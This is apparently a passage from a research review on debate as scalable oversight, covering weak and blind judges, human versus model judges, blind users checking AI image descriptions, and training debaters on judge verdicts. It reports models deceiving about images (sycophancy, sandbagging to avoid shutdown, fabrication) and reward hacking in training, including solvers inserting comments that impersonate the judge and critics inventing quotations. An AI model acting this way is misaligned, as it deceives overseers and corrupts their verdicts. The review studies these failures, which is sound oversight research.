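*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate helps a judge who has all the data. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. A weaker model, the judge, saw the full problem and the solution and ruled on whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

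The measure of success was macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for correct solutions with the F1 score for incorrect ones. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The score for incorrect solutions does the same with rejections. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

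The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking, according to a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
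| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, within noise | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, within noise | 67% | 53% |

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The debaters in all five rows were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

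*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. One programming problem was to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The proposer's program set this minimum too low. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. With the critic, the judge was given the correct minimum and a case that broke the program, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the total must be at least 5. The judge worked through the case and rejected the program.

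In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge made a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0, which the program did not contain, and then dismissed the objection with high confidence. This judge already had the code, the problem and a correct objection, so more information would not obviously have helped.

Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy when the judge was more capable. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first row with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the solutions, and left every transcript unchanged. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate, which reduced debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also reduced the advantage, to 7.3 points, mainly by improving the judge's verdicts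 after consultancy. Part of the original advantage therefore came from a prompt that had made the judge too suspicious of correct solutions.

The proposed conditions rest on only five pairings, and the three in which debate helped also involved the most capable models. In those three, judges who heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a judge who copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Independent checking should help more when a critic is trying to mislead, but these critics were free to give their honest opinion.

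Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who did not see the later rebuttals gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. Rebuttals may matter more when debate is used to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adding a turn let training with a deliberately weakened judge nearly match the validation accuracy of training with the standard judge without the extra turn.

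Debate did much worse in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study gave weak judges the full text of 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of two strong models was right. Choosing between the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%. The judges scored 49.2% after debates and 57.0% after reading separate explanations from the two models. They scored 19.6% on their own, but that isn't a fair baseline because they had to choose from all the options.

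Jiang and colleagues' judges did better, scoring 62.1%, with a method in which the models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. However, the models nearly always ended up agreeing, and the judge described in detail nearly always accepted the answer they agreed on. An overseer who always followed the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The method also assumes that the models are honest, so it is of little use to an overseer who needs to know whether they are.

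### Fictional worlds that vary both gaps

An experiment from April 2026 varied both the judge's ability and its access to the data. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, along with 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. No judge could have learned these facts beforehand, whereas a model may have learned much of a hidden Wikipedia article during training.

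Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, could read the description and debated for three rounds. One judge was the same 70-billion-parameter model, so it lacked only the data the debaters had. The other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which lacked the data and was also less capable. Neither judge could read the description, but in some conditions they could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement. That model was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

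The table gives the percentage of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 0.0 | – |

With no checks, the dishonest debater won about ten times as often against the weaker judge as against the stronger one. This suggests that a blind judge's accuracy depends heavily on the judge's ability.

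One, two or five checks gave the judges more information but made them less accurate. The experimenter found two main causes by reading debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them:

- **The check wrongly discredited a true claim.** A judge asked whether the description stated that someone had paid a penalty without dispute. The description recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed". The checking model said "no", which undermined the honest debater. Errors of this kind made up about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes.
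- **The check confirmed something true but irrelevant.** In a debate about whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy, for example, the dishonest debater could truthfully say that the country had lost its supply of tin. This does not show that the country ended up weaker, but a judge might take the confirmation as a reason to trust the debater. Such mistakes made up about 80% of the 8B judge's new errors.

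The wrong replies are partly a flaw in the experiment, and a better checking model might prevent them. But real overseers will also use imperfect tools, and they can misread a correct reply. Partial access to the data can therefore leave an overseer worse off than having no access, as in the earlier pump example.

The figure for 20 checks comes from 39 debates, while the others each come from 318. A judge that failed 1.9% of the time would still get all 39 right almost half the time, so the perfect score does not show that 20 checks are better than none. The 8B judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could also easily be chance.

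More seriously, the experiment did not measure how well the judges could guess without a debate. In the published example, the correct answer includes a date and a percentage, while the wrong answer has neither. If that was common, a judge could have done well by picking the more specific answer. The 1.9% figure would then overstate how well a blind judge can evaluate arguments. The design also cannot show whether the 8B judge did worse because it was weaker than the debaters or because it was too weak to judge any debate well.

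### Why an access gap flatters debate

When the judge lacks the data, comparing debate with an unaided judge favours debate, because the debate gives the judge facts as well as arguments and the unaided judge receives neither. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call this the weak baseline problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. A judge who has the data can already form a view without a debate, and a debate can persuade that judge to abandon a correct view.

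A simple calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy alone. Suppose that a debate corrects a share *c* of the judge's wrong verdicts and overturns a share *d* of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *c* is 40% and *d* is 10%. A blind judge who starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 percentage points. A judge who has the data and starts at 80% gains nothing, and one who starts at 90% loses 5 points. The debates are equally good in all three cases, but the more accurate judges have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose.

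An experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues shows that judges can lose right answers. It used 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Nothing was hidden from the judge, but some of the models arguing before it had a calculator and it did not. The researchers measured how strongly the judge believed the right answer when a model argued for it, and how strongly it believed the wrong answer when a model argued for that. The more the first exceeded the second, the more a model gained by arguing for the truth.

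Their published scores can be converted into how much more probability the judge gave the right answer than the wrong one. The difference was about 62 percentage points when the judge worked alone. It rose slightly, to 68 to 71 points, after debates, but fell to 14 to 18 after the judge had questioned a single consultant. The judge could solve most of the problems alone, but a consultant could talk it into either answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate, because reading one argument without asking questions left the difference at 61 points. These figures average over models with and without calculators, so they do not isolate the effect of the tool.

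Jiang and colleagues' results on graduate-level science questions show that a judge's starting point does not fully explain how much it gains from debate. Both weak judges scored 23 to 26% alone, about what guessing among four options would give, so they had as much room to improve as a blind judge. With the two pairs of debaters, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose to 64% and 69%, but the smaller Gemma 3 4B reached only 50% and 47%. Debate seems to help only if the judge can also use what the debaters say. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge fits this pattern, since it gained nothing from debate even when the article was hidden. An able blind judge has room to improve because it starts with little information, and it can usually follow the arguments.

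The risk that a judge will reject a correct answer also depends on the kind of debate. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, one debater always had to argue for the wrong answer, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution. In the pairings where debate helped, their judges rejected correct solutions about as often after debate as after consultancy. An overseer who already has a reasonable view of the data may therefore do better with a critic who can agree than with one who must always object.

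Researchers could test the explanation with questions that a blind judge and a less able judge with the data answer correctly equally often on their own, for example 60% of the time. Both judges would give a verdict before and after hearing debates by the same models. If the blind judge's accuracy still improved much more, and both judges understood the arguments equally well, a difference in starting accuracy could not be the reason. The explanation would also be doubtful if judges with the data almost never abandoned a right answer but still gained little from debate.

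## Who stands in for the human overseer

Most blind judges in recent experiments are language models, which are cheaper and faster than people. We can learn about human overseers from these models' verdicts only if people would respond similarly to the same arguments.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments with hidden stories, debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both human and model judges, compared with judges who had only the question. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for models. An experimenter who used only model judges would have been right that debate worked better than consultancy, but would have put its lead at 22 points instead of the 10 found with people.

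### People and models judging the same claims

When nothing is hidden from the judges, the judgments of people and models can move in opposite directions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares 507 human judgments with more than 75,000 by models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three turns. In the consultancies, a single copy defended the statement the researchers assigned to it.

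Each person judged a single debate or consultancy. In the main debate condition, they went through four steps.

1. They chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. The researchers used this choice to form roughly equal groups with correct and mistaken general beliefs.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. In this example, the United States had either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and given up.
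3. They read the debate. One debater cited Concorde's commercial flights, and the other argued that a government cannot ban something that does not exist.
4. They chose between the specific statements again.

The models answered the specific question before and after the debate. The table shows the results for models that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) | p-value |
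|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate produced a real but modest gain. It corrected many mistaken beliefs but did not clearly make people more accurate than chance. After the debates, 53 of 92 people were right, and 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time.

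### Different starting points

People started below 50% accuracy and most of the models above 80%, so those models had far fewer mistakes to correct. Converting the published percentages back into counts of changed answers makes the contrast with Claude Sonnet 4 look smaller.

- **People** corrected 19 of 54 wrong answers (35%) and abandoned 4 of 38 right ones (about one in ten).
- **Claude Sonnet 4** corrected 5 of 28 wrong answers (18%) and abandoned 17 of 162 right ones (also about one in ten).

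The model was no more likely than people to abandon a right answer. If people had started at 85% and changed their minds at the same rates, debate would have lowered their accuracy by about 4 points. This estimate is rough, because the counts are small and the questions Claude got wrong were probably harder than average.

GPT-5.2 began at almost the same level as Claude Sonnet 4 and improved, so the starting level cannot explain everything. An experimenter using a model in place of people would therefore get a different answer depending on the model.

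The researchers also tried to match the starting points by writing a true or false general belief into the models' instructions. Among those given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% after debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%, while people who held a false belief rose from 20% to 44%. But a model with such instructions is partly playing a role. It had probably learned the facts in training, and the researchers told it to answer from the assigned point of view but change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

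The study has a capability gap but no access gap, because the debaters had no document that the judges lacked. For the human judges, though, the gap was mostly in knowledge. They needed to know whether Concorde had carried passengers, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up. They could learn that fact from the debate, much as a blind judge would. The larger models usually knew it already, so they were in a different position from the human judges. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it provides missing information, and less when it has to overturn a belief.

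### Confidence and votes

After a consultancy (a conversation with a single AI adviser), people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but they were no more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence fell from 85 to 81. An experimenter who tested only that model would have missed the serious danger that such conversations may make human overseers more certain but no better informed.

Confidence also predicted accuracy less well here than in Khan and colleagues' debates over hidden stories. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% in the hidden-story debates. The verified quotes in those debates may have given judges better grounds for confidence.

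Groups of people did better than individuals. When the researchers combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had been assigned beliefs, the majority's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could easily be chance, and seven copies did not do significantly better. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them is a poor substitute for a panel of people.

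### People who cannot see the picture

Blind and low-vision people who use AI image descriptions are in much the same position as the judge in the image debates, because they rely on an AI that has the picture to describe it to them.

An early study shows how readily people can believe a wrong description. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 posts with automatic captions. Four captions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that this could happen. In one post, Hillary Clinton disagreed with people who say America's best days are behind it. The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant explained this by supposing that the skateboarder was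 old. She had said she only half trusted the captions and checked photographs with her daughter before sharing them, yet she thought she would probably have shared this one.

Participants could have used the text of the post to catch such errors, but they often invented a story that made the caption fit. In other cases, nothing in the text suggested an error. For example, one caption described two otters as a bear in the water, in a post that asked for wildlife photographs.

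MacLeod and colleagues then tested the wording of captions on 100 people with visual impairments. Some captions stated the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). People trusted captions that did not fit the post slightly less with the second wording, averaging 1.8 instead of 2.0 on a three-point scale. The wording did not change their trust in the captions overall.

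*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how many of an app's errors twelve blind and low-vision people caught when they used it at home to identify 15 groceries, twice each. They knew which 15 were in the set and could hold and shake them, though a can of Coca-Cola feels the same as a can of Diet Coke. They still caught only about half of the errors, and did not do significantly better the second time.

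Even so, checking was worth the effort. Participants rejected only about 4% of the correct labels. Hong and Kacorri's averages imply that participants were right about 85% of the time, compared with about 77% for someone who believed every label. This is a real case of the partial check in the pump example.

Newer systems make fewer obvious errors, but people may also trust them more. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks and submitted 551 diary entries. The app's first descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. When people asked follow-up questions, the app answered 22.2% incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. Some of the errors were hard to notice and potentially dangerous, such as giving a medicine dose as 200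 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5, but this overall rating does not show how many of the wrong answers they believed.

This finding matters for consultancy, where the judge relies mainly on asking questions. The judge's questions can draw out details the model omitted, but they can also push the model to report something it cannot read reliably.

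### How users check a description

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people, nearly all of them blind, about how they verify what such apps tell them. Many first tried an app on things they already knew. One participant used it in a familiar bar, where it named brands the bar did not sell. Another could tell by touch that what the app called an "ice pop" was a pack of corn on the cob. People sometimes doubted correct answers too. A teacher did not believe there was a vending machine in the staff room until a colleague confirmed it.

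The table sets out the main checks, with an equivalent for the power plant operator.

| Check | Equivalent at the plant | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Take another photograph or ask again | Put the same question to the AI several times | The AI makes the same mistake each time |
| Use a second app | Ask a different model to read the sensors | Both make the same mistake, or they disagree and nobody knows which is right |
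| Touch the object, or listen to it | Inspect the pump or use a separate instrument | Different conditions feel or sound the same |
| Compare the answer with the context | Compare the report with what the plant is doing | The error is plausible, or people explain the mismatch away |
| Ask a sighted person | Ask an expert who can read the data | No such expert is available |

Checking a result with a second app did not always work. One participant got conflicting answers from two apps about whether an object in the room was a clock or a hat. Another could not use a second app to check the buttons on a grill, because the buttons had symbols and the app was designed to read text. Participants also wanted to contest wrong results by sending corrections to the app. According to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), most platforms offer few features that help users understand errors, such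 as confidence ratings or several possible descriptions.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated the comparison of apps. Fifteen blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims about nine images. They had one description for some images and nine for others, three from each of three models, presented either as a list or as a summary of where the models' descriptions matched and differed.

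| What participants received | Unreliable claims reported per image | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Summary of the nine | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues say the summary made people 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims. That probably overstates the improvement, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one does, and the study counted the claims people reported, not the share of errors they caught. But the added suspicion was mostly justified. Of the 118 claims that people reported with the summary, 91 were false or could not be verified from the image, and 13 were correct.

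When people had several descriptions, they gave inconsistency as the reason for at least 94% of the claims they reported. When they had only one, the most common reason was a lack of detail. Like these people, the model that judged Adhikari and Lapata's image debates treated detail as a sign of credibility.

### Models that grade help for blind users

Researchers also use models to grade AI assistance for blind people, because human evaluation is expensive. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges on 312,365 judgment tasks about walking outdoors, finding things indoors and handling objects. The judges received the video along with the answer they assessed, so they were not blind.

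In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered a correct answer to include one of 12 kinds of failure, such as leaving out an important object or calling an unsafe path safe. The judge had two guesses to name the kind of failure. GPT-5.4 did best, at 52.6%, and the best open model scored 24.6%. Random guessing would score about 17%. Omissions were among the hardest failures to identify, even with the video available.

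Naming a failure is harder than noticing that one of two answers is worse. In a simpler test, the judge chose between a correct answer and a damaged copy, then chose again with the order reversed. GPT-5.4 chose the correct answer both times in 65.4% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. It also preferred its own answers to the reference answers in 94.2% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues treat this preference as bias, though some of GPT-5.4's answers may have been better than the references.

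*VIABLE* measures whether a model can catch errors, as a grader must, but a stand-in for a human overseer has to miss the errors that the human would miss. A model with a perfect score would be a poor stand-in for someone who accepts half of the wrong labels on groceries they are holding. Sighted people may be poor stand-ins too. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind users were more inclined than sighted evaluators to find AI answers plausible.

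### How far these users resemble other overseers

Blind and low-vision users are the closest real counterpart to the judge in an image debate. They have a strong reason to get the answer right, and like the judge, they rely on consistency, plausibility and detail. Their experience shows that people who know an AI makes mistakes can still accept a particular mistake.

Blind judges know the world that the AI is describing. Someone in their own kitchen can reject "accordion" as a description of an object on the counter. An overseer dealing with unfamiliar vibration data may have no such sense of what is implausible, and would probably catch fewer errors than the participants who held the groceries. However, an organisation that runs a power plant can pay for separate instruments and several independently built models, which few people have at home.

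The apps' errors in these studies were also accidental, so we can infer little from them about how many false reports people would catch from an AI that had learned which ones people believe.

The largest difference is that a blind person can often ask someone who sees the picture. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants checked an app's output with a sighted partner and learned that it had trouble reading colourful packaging. The participant then knew when to be careful, even when the partner was out. An overseer with a long log can likewise learn when to be careful by reading some of its pages. Asking someone else to look at the screen would not help the owner of the diamond, because that person would see the same diamond.

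## AI that misleads or is trained to win the judge over

The apps that described groceries to blind users made mistakes, but nobody had trained them on which mistakes those users believed. In most blind-judge experiments, the verdict likewise has no effect on how the debaters argue next time. Adhikari and Lapata trained models on their judge's explanations but did not reward debaters for winning. If developers use the verdict as a reward, a model learns to say whatever earns approval, including any falsehood that the judge cannot tell from the truth.

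### How a good judge can become a bad one

Suppose a model describes images to a blind judge. Of every 100 descriptions, 80 are true, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Another 19 are unconvincing falsehoods, and the judge accepts 10% of those. The last is a convincing falsehood, of a kind the judge accepts 99% of the time. Overall, the judge assesses about 89% of the descriptions correctly, which would look like a good result in a published experiment.

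Now suppose each round of training changes how common each kind of description is in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. The ratio of smooth falsehoods to true descriptions then grows by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1 per round. After 46 rounds the two are equally common. After 100 rounds, more than 99% of the descriptions are smooth falsehoods, and the judge is right less than 2% of the time.

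These numbers are invented, and real training might never find such a falsehood. But the example shows why a judge's accuracy with untrained models does not predict its accuracy once its verdicts are used as rewards. A blind judge also can't check claims against the image, which would expose some plausible falsehoods. The model can mislead the judge without tampering with any measurement, and it may end up much like the human simulator in the vault example.

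### Models that misreport what they see

Some models already mislead users about images without any such training. *Debate with Images* (Fang, Hou and colleagues, ICML 2026) collects 1,013 cases of this in a benchmark called MM-DeceptionBench. The paper calls an answer deceptive if it misrepresents how the model interpreted the image in its written reasoning before answering, so simply misreading an image does not count.

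| Category | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Changes its interpretation to please the user | Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that a paper-cut could show either a cup or two faces, but told its maker, who disliked contradiction, only about the cup |
| Sandbagging | Pretends to see or understand less than it does | It analyses an image badly so that nobody shuts it down for being too capable |
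| Bluffing | Pretends to see or understand more than it does | It says it can tell from one photograph who was responsible for a ship collision |
| Obfuscation | Hides what it sees behind technical language | It disguises a mismatch between a picture and the user's request |
| Deliberate omission | Leaves out something important | It writes an advertisement for a beach and ignores the visible pollution |
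| Fabrication | Adds things that are not in the image | It invents details to support a promotion |

The benchmark does not show how common such behaviour is, because the annotators reworked each case until models behaved deceptively.

To detect the deception, Fang and colleagues gave a judge the image, the request, the model's reasoning and its answer. In their main method, other models first debated whether the answer was deceptive. The debaters could support their arguments by having software zoom in on the original image, mark part of it, separate objects or estimate distances. In one case, a model noted in its reasoning that a wide-angle lens exaggerated the size of a kitchen, then told the user that the kitchen was very spacious. A debater could challenge that answer with the estimated distances.

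The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels, in percent.

| Judge | No debate | Debate in text only | Debate with visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6 | 72.0 | 77.3 |

Adding visual evidence to text-only debate raised scores by 2.3 to 5.5 points. The published error rates imply that about 71% of the answers were deceptive, so a judge who called every answer deceptive would score about 71%. GPT-4o alone missed half of the deceptive answers and scored below that baseline, and with debate it scored only about 5 points above it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, still shows a real improvement for GPT-4o with debate, from 0.30 to 0.46.

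A blind judge could not expect the same gains, because it would have no image and could not interpret a close-up of one. It would also usually lack the model's private reasoning, which reveals the deception in the kitchen case.

Fang and colleagues also argue that lying about an image takes more evidence than telling the truth, because a liar has to avoid the parts that contradict the lie, draw attention elsewhere and keep the story consistent. Their argument is plausible when software takes the evidence from the real image. When a blind judge has only the debaters' words, a false sentence is as easy to write as a true one, and the liar only has to keep the story consistent.

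They also offer a proof that visual evidence slows the loss of information during a debate. It assumes that each round of a text-only debate keeps at most a share γ of the information that the previous argument conveyed about the image *x*. For the argument *a*ₙ in round *n*, this gives

I(*x*; *a*ₙ) ≤ γⁿ⁻¹ I(*x*; *a*₁).

If γ is 0.8, at most 64% of the information remains in the third round. This would be a problem for blind judges, but it assumes that each round draws only on the one before, which doesn't fit a debate well. Debaters can look at the image again before each argument, and a judge who keeps the whole transcript still has what the first round conveyed.

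### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A model may also describe an image it never received, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. They asked frontier models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying any images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most of the models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

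AI descriptions of images that the AI had not received included details such as specific car number plates and expiry dates. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying them, 200 times each, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Some of the conditions it named, such as heart attacks, would need urgent treatment. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between descriptions of missing images and descriptions of real ones. Detail is therefore a poor way for a blind judge to tell whether a debater has looked at the image.

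A model may also receive the wrong file, such as an old screenshot or another patient's scan. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with blank and wrong images. Before any extra training, the models treated these as valid evidence in 45 to 88% of cases. Training them on similar examples in which the correct response was to decline reduced the rate to between 3 and 18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray. The training also caused some wrong refusals, with one model, trained four times, declining between 3.5 and 25% of valid images.

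Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages to what ordinary training rewards. A model that ignores the image can have an average penalty only I(A; V | Q) higher than the best possible model's, where V is the image, Q the question and A the answer. This is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. For a yes/no question that the image settles, it is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.29 bits if the answer to 95% of such questions is "yes". Ordinary training also contains no examples of what to do when the image is missing.

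This undermines a basic assumption of the blind-judge experiment, that the informed model has the data. If an upload fails, two debaters may argue about pictures they have both invented, and the judge cannot tell.

Trusted software could test whether the debaters use the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, since answers that hardly change are a warning sign. *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* (2026) applies a related test to groups of debating models, changing the image to find which ones fail to detect the change. A blind judge could use the results, because nobody has to interpret an image to replace it with a blank one.

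Another option is to examine the model's internal activations. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for responses that a model would have given in nearly the same words without the image. Simple probes on single responses identified these with 57 to 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference between matched pairs of responses reached 71 to 97%, but an overseer with a single report has no matched pair. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes answers from the wording of the question and sometimes forms a false picture internally, but they have not yet shown that these mechanisms cause the behaviour.

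### Training models on a judge's verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters with a judge that lacked the data. Two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters debated questions about QuALITY stories, and the only parts of each story the judge could read were verified quotes the debaters chose. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a more capable model, which the researchers had trained on verdicts from earlier experiments. Before that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

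The debaters first learned to imitate old transcripts. They then debated copies of themselves, and training favoured speeches that made the judge more confident in their side. Their win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

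After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The trained consultants seemed to quote less, and nearly all the quotes in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The debaters that did best with the judge used in training also did best with GPT-4o as the judge, but the two judges agreed much less about the consultants. The consultants may have learned tricks that worked only on the judge they trained with.

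Across all stages of training, the judge averaged 68% after reading one consultant, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% after reading a debate. So most of the benefit came from reading evidence for both answers. Rebuttals added little, and debates with one round worked just as well.

More recent experiments have used mathematics problems, with a judge that sees the whole problem but is less capable than the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent experiment from 2026 in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote solutions, another copy criticised them, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge. Solutions were more accurate after this training than after training with the judge alone, but less accurate than after training on the correct answers.

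But the critic learned to exploit the judge. It attacked every solution in harsh language, and in the longer debates it first agreed with a solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts got much worse, mostly because the judge rejected correct solutions. These results come from one training run per setup.

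Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse, because training depends on which solutions earn more reward. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct solutions and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn three times as much reward as wrong ones on average, but an overseer who used those verdicts to decide which solutions to trust would reject most of the correct ones.

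*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judges the work and its verdicts serve as the reward. A single model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was both solver and critic, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

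In the standard version, without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the standard version and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because an overseer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

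This result depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers think players exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. The researchers also found signs that tricks for fooling the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

Another test used a weakened judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its replies limited to under 50 words. The critic then made up quotations from the solution, and these easily swayed the judge, even though it could see the solution. A blind judge cannot check quotations, so it would probably be even easier to fool this way.

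| Experiment | Did the judge lack data? | Was the judge less able? | Effect of training with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes, apart from verified quotes | No | More accurate verdicts |
| Qwen solver and critic, Llama judge | No | Yes | More accurate solutions, less accurate verdicts |
| Gemini solver and critic, smaller Gemini judge | No | Yes, once training had begun to improve the solver | More accurate solutions, verdicts mostly stable |

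### Why an opponent might protect a blind judge

None of these experiments trained debaters against a judge with no way to check anything. The case for using debate there rests on an argument with three steps:

1. The judge cannot compare a claim with the image, but the opposing model can.
2. The opponent earns reward by exposing a false claim, so it has a reason to look for one.
3. If true objections persuade the judge more often than false ones, lying loses more debates than it wins, and training favours the truth.

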